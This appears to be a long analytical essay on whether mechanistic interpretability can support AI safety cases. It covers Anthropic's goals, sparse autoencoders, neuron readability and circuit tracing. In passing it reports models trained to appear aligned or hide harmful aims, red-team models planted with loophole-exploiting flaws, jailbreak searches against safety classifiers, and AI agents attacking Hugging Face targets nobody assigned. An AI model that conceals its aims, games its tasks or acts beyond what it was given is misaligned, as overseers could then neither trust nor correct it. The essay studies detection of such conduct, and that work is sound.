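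This would make interpretability a necessary part of the safety case, but probably not the main part. Amodei wanted developers to use the scan together with other techniques, and he added in a footnote that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk. He was also predicting what Anthropic would do, so a later safety case without a scan would prove him wrong without breaking any commitment in the essay.

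In another footnote, Amodei said he wanted interpretability to be the test set for alignment. Machine-learning researchers keep a test set out of training because a model can do well on its training data without having learned anything general. Similarly, training may teach a model to *appear* aligned, and a check that played no part in training could reveal whether it is. Amodei concluded that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on interpretability results, and should avoid using the same diagnosis too many times to guide changes during one production run.

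The second rule limits his comparison with medicine, in which a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working. Suppose a scan misses a harmful aim 10% of the time. Suppose also that retraining never removes the aim, but changes the network enough that the scan has a fresh 10% chance of missing it. If the developer retrains after every alarm, the probability that one of the first ten versions passes is

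1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A clean scan would be good evidence on the first attempt but much weaker evidence after nine alarms. A safety case that relied on the scan would therefore have to state how many earlier versions had failed it.

Amodei supported his optimism by citing an exercise in which a red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several blue teams tried to identify it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability productively. This is encouraging, but the blue teams knew that there was a flaw to find. Before a release, investigators don't know whether a model has a flaw, and they also have to decide when they have searched enough.

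### What it would take to meet the 2027 goal

In the same essay, Amodei stated Anthropic's best-known goal for the research, which is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not explain how to tell whether Anthropic had met this goal, and the wording allows very different answers.

"Reliably" has to cover both missed problems and false alarms. If a scan checks for 20 kinds of problem with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, and the errors are independent, a model with no problems has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Developers would soon learn to ignore such a scan, even if it missed few problems.

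Establishing the detection rate also takes many test models. A scan that catches 95% of planted flaws would catch the flaw in all of 59 test models just under 5% of the time, so a developer would need 59 successes in a row to say with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 95%. Each test requires a model with a flaw that the people running the scan don't know about. Even then, the result would apply only to planted flaws, which may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

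Nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so Anthropic can't check directly whether the scan finds "most" of them. It could measure the share of planted flaws that the scan finds. It could also wait for users, testers and accidents to reveal problems in released models, then count how many the scan had already found. Neither measure includes problems that stay hidden from everyone, which are the ones interpretability is supposed to find.

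The result also depends on whether the count treats all problems as equal. A scan that found nine kinds of problem out of ten would have found most of them, even if the tenth was deception. And the word covers everything from just over half to nearly all. Take a developer that thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a harmful aim, and assume that the scan never raises a false alarm. If the scan detects 51% of such aims, a clean result lowers the probability to

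(0.10 × 0.49) / (0.10 × 0.49 + 0.90) ≈ 0.052

or about 5%. If it detects 95%, the probability falls to about 0.6%. Both scans detect "most" harmful aims, but the second supports a much stronger safety case.

"Problems" is the vaguest of the three words. Amodei's description of the brain scan includes different kinds of problems, and each would need its own test. A tendency to deceive may show only in certain situations. Jailbreaks depend on the prompt, and one model may have a huge number of them. A cognitive weakness, such as poor spatial reasoning, may do no harm and is usually easy to measure from the outside. Interpretability could be good at detecting cognitive weaknesses and bad at detecting a tendency to deceive, and an average over all three kinds would hide the difference.

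What counts as detection also matters. A researcher might find a suspicious feature only after a behavioural test has shown where to look, which is a smaller achievement than finding the problem without that help. The date is ambiguous too, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

Outsiders could judge whether the goal had been met if Anthropic specified these things in advance. Anthropic could publish a list of problem types, weighted by severity, and have a separate team build flawed and sound models. It could then set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and report what interpretability found that behavioural methods had missed. If Anthropic met such a goal with a high detection rate, interpretability could be a necessary part of its safety cases. Interpretability still wouldn't provide the guarantee Anthropic hoped for in 2023, because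 it would miss some problems.

### From an essay to a dated goal

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is a public list of safety goals that the company uses partly to coordinate and prioritise work across its departments. Its *Previous goals* (2026) page archives the wording of goals no longer on the list. On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", with a target date of October 1 and stated levels of confidence. The Constitution is the document in which the company explains what kind of entity it wants Claude to be and which principles it hopes Claude will follow.

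One half of the goal covered keeping the public Constitution up to date and checking a representative sample of training data and rewards against it. The other half covered alignment assessments, in which Anthropic examines Claude's patterns of behaviour and compares them with the spirit of the Constitution. These assessments are a form of alignment audit, a structured search for unwanted aims or tendencies in a model. Anthropic promised to use both interpretability and other techniques in them, but said only that it would "aim" to use interpretability in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone".

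By the removal test, interpretability need only be a useful addition to meet this goal. It could reveal something that behavioural tests missed, such as a minor bad habit, and the conclusion that the model is safe to release might still stand without interpretability. Anthropic also planned to test its assessments on models deliberately trained to be misaligned, known as model organisms. It reserved the right to take another approach if its Risk Reports, which analyse the dangers of its models, came to rest mainly on something other than audits. Its safety arguments might therefore not depend mainly on audits, or on the interpretability work within them.

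The Roadmap's aims were much more modest than those Olah described in 2023, but they covered only the next seven months, while Olah was describing what the field might achieve one day. Anthropic could set a small goal for October and still have ambitious long-term hopes. The Roadmap does show which goals Anthropic was willing to set a date for.

Even for this small goal, Anthropic had high confidence that it could achieve the other parts of the alignment assessments but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, partly because such work on a new model might not be finished before release. It also had only moderate confidence in the half of the goal on the Constitution and training data. A July 10 revision clarified when Anthropic had to update the public Constitution but did not change the passage on interpretability.

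"Meaningful signal" is easier to test than "most model problems" because testing it requires a comparison, not a count of all the problems a model has. One team could audit a set of flawed models using only their outputs, while an equally skilled team with the same amount of time also examined the models' activations. If the first team found 12 of 20 planted flaws and the second found 15, that would be some evidence that interpretability helped, although a difference of three could be due to chance. The Roadmap goal did not specify such a comparison or how large a difference would be meaningful.

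Another goal on the same list did include a comparison. Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It built an automated system and compared it with the participants' submissions on eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological-weapons misuse. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Readers can see what Anthropic measured and why it declared the goal complete, even if they disagree about whether this was the right test.

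### The retirement of the goal

On October 19, 2026, eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic took the goal on the Constitution off the Roadmap and listed it as "retired". It marked the jailbreak goal as completed in the same update.

Anthropic gave a mostly positive account of what it had done. It said it had kept the Constitution public and up to date, used an automated alignment assessment to measure how well models followed it, and reported the results for every model it assessed. It also said that interpretability had become "an important part" of its methods for assessing alignment, and that all recent system cards, its published reports on its models, included interpretability evidence. Finally, it said it had tested its alignment arguments on model organisms and published the findings in its Risk Reports.

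Anthropic had not run the tests on model organisms as extensively as it intended when it wrote the goal. It had also stopped routinely running the check on training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat on a sample of the data found nothing either.

The update does not answer the main question about interpretability, which is whether it provided meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods. Anthropic had set that as its aim in February. An "important part" of a method may still produce nothing that behavioural tests would miss, and a system card can include interpretability evidence that only confirms what those tests showed. The limited testing on model organisms makes this harder to judge, because models with known flaws are one of the few ways auditors can find out what each method misses.

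Anthropic did not set a new alignment goal in its place. It said it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment, and that it would publish more about its thinking. For now, it kept one commitment, to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer version. The five goals left on the public list cover security, investigations of attacks, monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, and two policy proposals, and none includes a target for interpretability. The Roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the measures Anthropic expects to have in place by the time AI could automate the work of top research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

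Dropping a goal that has stopped being useful can be reasonable. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that a company that gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements may spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little. The check on training data looks like one of these items. The argument applies less well to interpretability, which Anthropic said had become more important to its assessments. The company could have dropped the data check and kept a more precise version of the interpretability aim. Anthropic says in the Roadmap that it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot carry them out. Whether retiring this goal is consistent with that statement depends on the goals Anthropic publishes next.

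### What Amodei has said since

Retiring the Roadmap goal did not cancel the 2027 goal, because the two had different wording and deadlines. Amodei's 2026 essays suggest how his view of interpretability has developed, but they don't settle what happened to the 2027 goal.

Amodei still accepted the need premise in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that dangerous tendencies could arise in training and fail to appear in tests or small-scale use, because models are known to behave differently in different circumstances. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, however, mentioned neither interpretability nor the 2027 goal. In it he proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and that governments have the power to block a model that fails. A year earlier he had argued against requiring companies to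 perform brain scans, because the practice was so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should specify. His 2026 proposal would make testing compulsory but would not require testers to look inside the model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he also wrote that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. This makes it seem unlikely that a method will soon detect most of their problems reliably, though not impossible, since a doctor can detect many diseases without understanding most of the body's chemistry.

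In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies would slow down without compelling evidence of danger, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". Infobae reports that two other things convinced him in 2026 that they should slow down. One was the speed of recent progress, driven partly by AI systems that help to build their successors. The other was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the agents went after targets that nobody had given them. People could observe both without examining a model's activations. This counts against his prediction about where the evidence would come from. It is less relevant to the need premise, which concerns models that conceal their aims, because these agents had acted on theirs.

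Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, "how well we can look inside it", and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. As in the brain-scan essay, he treats interpretability as one of several conditions for safety, and he does not say here how reliable it must be. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the 2027 goal, has revised it or has dropped it.

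## Whether models are made of parts people can understand

The legibility premise requires a description of the model's internals in terms relevant to safety, though no one has to understand the whole model at once. Such a description needs units, like organs in anatomy. From 2023, most work in mechanistic interpretability used features as the units and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find them.

### What thirty million features seemed to show

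In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of one layer in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers trained SAEs on that layer's activations. The largest SAE had room for about 34 million features. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code, flattery and deceit. Many responded to the same idea in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. A commercial model seemed to be made of parts people could name, and the remaining job seemed to be finding the rest. If a model holds a billion concepts, as Amodei guessed, 30 million features would be 3% of them.

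Even 3% is too high, because about 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 12 million features, or 1.2% of a billion. The researchers also failed to find features for some concepts they knew the model had. Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but they found features for only about 60% of them. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that mapping what a model represents does not explain all its computation or show, by itself, that the model has become safer.

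The percentage also makes sense only if there is a fixed number of concepts to find. In their small model, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger SAE on the same layer had three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Nobody on the team had expected the third, so they learned something from the split. But if features keep splitting as SAEs get larger, the number of concepts depends partly on the size of the SAE, and "3% of the model" has no definite meaning.

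### Features in a network that has learned nothing

If SAE features are the model's own parts, an SAE should do badly on a network that has not learned anything. Researchers tested this on open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to almost 7 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, ran ordinary text through the networks, and trained SAEs on the activations. They then measured how well each SAE rebuilt the activations and how easy its features were to interpret. To measure interpretability, they had a language model label each feature, then tested whether the label helped to pick out new passages that activated the feature.

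In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. This can happen because text has a structure of its own, and a random network still turns different words into different activations. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that is active only on the word "bank". The label "the word bank" is then correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned to do with the word.

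The experiment undermines the inference that a high average score means a team has found the model's parts. A team that reports clear labels for most of its features needs to run the same test on a random network before the score means much. The experiment doesn't show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is an artefact. Amplifying that feature changed what Claude talked about, which is a different kind of evidence, and the researchers think that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation.

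### Two runs, two lists

The list also depends on the random values from which SAE training starts. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model, using the same texts and changing only the starting values. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and only about 30% of them were shared between runs. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than a newer design that fixes how many features may be active at once. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations but not a universal list of what the model uses.

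A defender of SAEs can reply that both lists are samples from a longer one. If a layer had a million equally findable features and each run picked 131,000 at random, the two lists would share only about 13%, so an overlap of 30% doesn't prove that the features are arbitrary. The features could still be real, but SAEs would be less useful for safety, because an auditor who trains one and finds no feature for concealment may have drawn a sample that left it out.

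The labels also fit less well on closer inspection. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might turn out to be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to the label.

### What the SAE leaves out

Researchers usually judge an SAE's reconstruction by how much of the variance in the activations it explains. SAEs explained at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and often explain more than 90% for other models. *stefanhex's shortform* provides a baseline that makes those figures less impressive. K-means clustering explains 72 to 87% of the variance by sorting activations into groups and replacing each one with its group's average, which is equivalent to an SAE that can use only one feature at a time. With a preliminary step that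 extracts the main directions of variation, clustering does roughly as well as basic SAEs.

The small part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to rebuild can still matter a great deal to the model's performance. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. Its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part therefore included much of what made GPT-4 better than the weaker model, and a developer worried about subtle or advanced behaviour would want to look there first.

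Larger SAEs shrink the remainder, but the problem may be the kind of unit they look for. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* reports that SAEs consistently fail to remove polysemanticity even when they rebuild activations accurately, and proposes that networks store how features combine as well as which ones are present. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* collects evidence that many concepts lie along curves or surfaces in a model's activations. For example, the days of the week form a loop, and colours lie on a smooth surface arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. An SAE that gave each day its own feature would describe every day correctly but miss the order of the days, which a model may rely on to count forward from Saturday.

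### The comparison with simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more practical test in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team compared ways to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that had not appeared in the training examples. One detector was an ordinary probe on the raw activations, and the others were probes that could use only a few SAE features.

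The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used the single best SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, the SAE detector did well on new prompts that resembled the training examples, but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. The team trained SAEs specifically on chat data, which closed about half the gap.

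These results cast some doubt on the view that SAE features are the model's own concepts. A model trained to refuse harmful requests presumably represents harmful intent. If it does so with one concept, and SAEs find the model's concepts, one feature should have been enough to detect it, or at least a handful that kept working on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE may have split the concept into fragments or lost part of it in the reconstruction error. "Harmful intent" may also be the researchers' category and not the model's, in which case the single feature's failure is only weak evidence against this view.

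Goodfire, a start-up that builds interpretability tools, has run into the same problem. Two of its staff discussed on a podcast episode, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

The comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what to look for. The DeepMind team found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing accidental patterns in its own datasets, and treats them as one tool among others. An SAE can suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought of. This is useful, but it is a much weaker claim than the one that thirty million features seemed to support in 2024.

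### Whether an explanation can be short enough

Bad results for SAEs might mean only that researchers need a better tool. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They argue that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour emerges from an enormous number of interactions. Meteorologists do not forecast storms by tracking molecules. And if a few rules were enough to recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, programmers would have written them decades ago, without needing to train a network.

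The open model Qwen3-32B has about 33 billion parameters, which take up about 65 gigabytes at two bytes each. A long book holds about one megabyte of text, so an explanation that one person could read from cover to cover would have to be about 65,000 times smaller than the model. Some of the parameters are surely redundant, but Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can shrink a model this far without losing what matters.

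They also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly decided a network's answer, looked convincing until researchers found that some of them barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. In 2023 a DeepMind team studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Its explanation was only partly correct when the team replaced the letters A to D with random labels. SAEs are the latest example. This record is evidence against particular methods, and it would look much the same if the problem were hard but solvable.

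Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, has expressed a similar doubt. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* quotes him as saying in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, people will probably never interpret what happens inside neural networks, though they may get some interesting clues. He hoped developers could instead make AI systems reach their answers through a process that breaks down into interpretable parts.

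The simplest reply is that an explanation doesn't have to include every detail. Thermodynamics describes a steam engine with a few quantities and ignores individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott agree, and use this point to support their own proposal, which is to study patterns across the whole network that correspond to large-scale properties such as honesty. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, called representation engineering. It still involves reading and steering activations, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are arguing against the *mechanistic* branch of interpretability, not the legibility premise as a whole. A developer could accept their whole argument and still build a safety case on a probe for dishonesty, with the limits that any probe has.

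Another reply is that researchers can examine a model more fully than biologists can examine an organism. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball of OpenAI compares the intricacy of a language model's computations to that of biochemistry, but notes that researchers have perfect information about what goes on inside the network. They can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change one number at a time. This doesn't make the explanation shorter, but it makes each part easier to check. It also weakens the analogy with the weather, because forecasters can't measure everything or repeat a storm.

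The compression argument is also weaker against a long explanation that nobody reads in full. No one understands every part of an airliner, yet engineers can find the part that matters and check it. The Dallas circuit shows that some of a model's behaviour can be explained in a paragraph. AI agents could compile the other 65,000 volumes, but people would need good reason to trust those agents, which was the difficulty Olah raised in 2023. Hendrycks and Hiscott have therefore made a good case against expecting a small set of readable rules, but they have not shown that the parts themselves are unreadable. One of the people who first persuaded the field that the parts were unreadable has changed his mind.

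### Cammarata's second look at the cat and car neuron

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on the website of Goodfire, where he now works. He had co-written *Zoom In*, the 2020 study that made polysemantic neurons famous. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the new essay's claim, because customers are more likely to pay for tools that read a model if they believe that models are readable. The company has deployed a tool at Rakuten, an online retailer, that uses interpretability to detect personal data, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it was valued at $1.25 billion in February. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside checks, but it doesn't show that Cammarata is wrong, and his essay contradicts his own earlier work.

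Cammarata claims that researchers can understand a network through its neurons, without first training a second network to untangle them. His essay, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, begins with the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata looked again at the familiar grid of images for a single thing they might have in common, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train to the list and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron.

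This conflicts with what researchers used to believe. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an older explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how to test whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars is detecting a shared property such as sleekness. If it were, images generated to activate it would also include snakes and ferrets. The explainer reports that researchers ran such experiments and found only cats and cars. Cammarata's foxes and pool tables are the kind of evidence those experiments did not find.

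The neuron may respond to more than the V shape. *Zoom In* had also found that it responds to furry legs, which don't obviously form a V. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what links them. That is a weaker claim than the one in most headlines. A pure V detector would respond equally to a V cut out of cardboard, so if the neuron prefers cats and cars to other V-shaped things, the shape alone doesn't explain its responses.

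Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. As a neuron learns, it comes to detect things that resemble what it already detects, then things that resemble those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. On this account, the meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, whereas superposition puts unrelated concepts together because they rarely occur at the same time.

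If superposition explains a puzzling neuron, a closer look should keep turning up unrelated meanings, whereas if Cammarata is right, it should reveal a connection. He describes a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to Base64 strings in web addresses and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded strings contained "pr" words, and a translation of the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr". A single case chosen by the author proves little, but it illustrates how a neuron can look random to a reader who doesn't recognize a pattern the model has learned.

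A reader had already raised a similar idea in a comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, using the example of a hypothetical neuron that tracks entropy. Entropy is a physical quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. A researcher who knew about temperature but not entropy would conclude that the neuron had two unrelated meanings. Cammarata makes a similar claim about most of the network.

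He also found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Olah and colleagues had taken one layer, which spreads its car signal over dog neurons, as an example of superposition. If the pose finding is right, the layer might instead send the signal to those neurons because a car and a dog can face the same way.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In many recent models, a neuron's output can be negative as well as positive, and the two ends of its range, called poles, may respond to different things. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. In 2023 he had been able to interpret only 1.7% of its neurons, but he now estimates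 that about 70% have one main meaning.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Cammarata counted | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| What counts as success | A short explanation by GPT-4 captures over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with small offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

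The definition of success changed between the columns. The sample size of 500 is not a weakness, because if the true figure for GPT-2 XL were 70%, a random sample of that size would usually give a figure within 4 percentage points of it.

The 2023 figure seems to come from an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that these explanations captured more than half the variance in activity for 5,203 neurons, which is 1.7% of 307,200. An explanation passed only if it predicted how active the neuron would be, which is a harder test than having a reviewer look at the neuron and judge whether it has one main meaning.

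In an invented version of the "iy" neuron, 40% of the variance in its activity comes from words that contain "iy", 25% from phrases like "do it yourself", and 35% from weak responses to all sorts of other text. The explanation "words containing iy" captures only the first 40%, so the neuron would have failed in 2023. In 2026 a reviewer could count the same neuron as having one main function with an offshoot, which would raise the success rate even though nobody understood the neuron any better.

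Better tools also account for some of the increase. GPT-4 may have written poor explanations for neurons that had good ones, so the 1.7% figure did not estimate how many neurons make sense. HeadTopics notes that Cammarata describes it as coming from the project's most generous measure, but that measure was still a test of prediction. To separate the two effects, someone could take the same 500 neurons, have a current AI system explain them, and apply the old threshold to text that the system had not seen. The increase would be mostly due to better tools if 60% passed, and mostly due to the change in definition if only 5% did.

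The comparison between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B also mixes the effects of two changes, a larger model and counting poles instead of whole neurons. Cammarata thinks larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, which would explain a rise from 70% to 90%. But counting the positive and negative poles separately also makes the result look better. A neuron that responds to legal terms at its positive pole and to recipes at its negative pole would count as two clean poles, even though the neuron as a whole has two unrelated meanings.

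Other researchers get a different answer when they count differently. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break down what a neuron responds to into simple conditions and then group these by meaning. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, one version of the method found about five groups per neuron. One example neuron has a group for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Cammarata might call these a main job with offshoots. Neither count is wrong, so the claim that "90% have one main job" can't be assessed without the rule for deciding when two meanings count as the same.

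Cammarata's essay presents the idea that models are made of understandable parts as a working hypothesis, and it does not give enough detail to settle the question. He says a technical companion paper will describe the language-model experiments. When IBTimes UK reported on the essay, that paper had not been published and the work had not been peer reviewed. He also reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves that evidence to the companion paper too.

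### Support from other work, and the objections

Independent work supports Cammarata's broader claim that neurons deserve another look. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features as units for tracing circuits and found that neurons gave equally sparse descriptions. About a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects. They also repeated the Dallas exercise and found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as the one from a city to its state. If neurons work this well, researchers can avoid the extra computation an SAE requires and the errors it adds. But sparsity means only that few neurons matter to a given task, and each of those neurons could still have several meanings.

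There is also still evidence for superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2023 study of the Pythia models in which many neurons were polysemantic, but researchers could cleanly recover concepts from small combinations of them, as superposition predicts. A commenter in *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argues on theoretical grounds that if most concepts are absent from most texts and the model trains for long enough, overlapping some concepts is more efficient than keeping them all separate. The commenter finds it surprising that single neurons ever line up with single concepts. Cammarata's evidence could show that superposition is rarer than researchers thought, but it falls well short of supporting his wish to explain nearly everything with one principle.

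Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. An example that Ball invented to support the essay illustrates the problem. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until one realises that Italy manufactures or grows them all. But Italy produces a great many things, as does Germany, and anyone who looks long enough at six items will find something they share. The label is credible only if it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to other items, for instance that it responds to espresso machines but not to German cameras.

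Most interpretability researchers seem to have reacted as Nanda did. Some OpenAI staff greeted the essay as a major moment in the history of science, but Evžen Wybitul, whose comment Mowshowitz quotes, observed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were saying that it was fine. Gao led the work on GPT-4's SAE, so he knows how hard it is to describe a model's activations completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered with a sceptical parable. Mowshowitz considers the essay an important update about how networks form, but rejects the idea that interpretability is about to be solved. He points out that nobody has shown a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%.

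### From readable neurons to a readable model

If the companion paper confirms all the figures, 2 to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B would remain unexplained. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so that would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. The rest would have labels such as "V shape" or, in one of Cammarata's examples, a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. An auditor would still have to work out from these labels whether the model deceives people.

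Nanda's other objection is that the meaning of a combination of neurons may not be apparent from the individual neurons. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. If 1,000 neurons are active together, they form 499,500 pairs, and most of a network's work involves combinations of many more than two neurons. Researchers therefore have to explain how neurons connect as well as what each responds to.

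Cammarata agrees that connections matter. He now thinks of a neuron less as a noun than as a gate that lets some information through and blocks the rest. He also argues that understanding the whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept, such as "deception". He considers that concept a useful place to start, but expects the mechanisms behind it to have a fine structure that no one can guess in advance. Each neuron that researchers explain also narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. This is an attractive answer to the problem of combinations, but he calls the strongest version of it highly speculative, and the published figures are counts of individual neurons.

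Neurons are also only part of a transformer, and the attention layers need their own explanation. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, does not expect a single tool to work best for every part. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he said neurons are already fairly tractable but proposed other methods for attention and for the activations that pass from layer to layer.

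Someone could also understand every part of a system and still find no part that corresponds to the property of interest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to a rival designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and helped to predict the program's moves, but no line of its code was about bringing the queen out early. The tendency came from many rules about other things. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity questions the related assumption that a model's features are all there is to find in it.

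Similarly, a language model could be inclined to hide its mistakes without having a feature or neuron for hiding them. An auditor would have to derive the inclination from how the parts interact, as one would derive the early queen from the chess program's rules. This is feasible for the chess program because a programmer can run the rules on any position and see which move the program chooses. In language models, researchers have so far done something comparable for short prompts like the one about Dallas, and only for a minority of those they tried.

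## Whether the methods keep working as models grow and change

The Dallas prompt is one short sentence, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model of October 2024. The scale premise requires researchers to reach a similar understanding of much larger models that write thousands of words before they answer. The methods must also keep working when developers change how they design and train their models.

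### How researchers trace a circuit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind the Dallas result. The researchers first train a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts the outputs of a layer's neurons from their inputs, so it can replace those neurons. Each of its features reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. As with an SAE, training penalises errors and heavy use of features.

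The replacement model uses these features in place of the neurons. For a small 18-layer language model, a replacement with ten million features predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy cases.

A copy whose output differs from the original's half the time is too inaccurate for studying a particular prompt, so the researchers make a closer one. They record where the original's attention layers moved information on that prompt and hold this pattern fixed. They also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The copy's output then matches the original's exactly, but only because of these corrections.

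With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

These effects are the arrows in the attribution graph, and a feature's total input is the sum of the arrows that point to it. For example, a "say Austin" feature might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from "Texas", 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from "say a capital", and 0.8 from the corrections. The graph explains the first two inputs, which make up 80% of the total. The corrections make up the other 20% and appear as an error node, which has no label and no arrows leading into it.

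The graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it to make it readable, which discards part of the explanation. A completeness score measures how fully features account for the inputs to the important nodes. In one example, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

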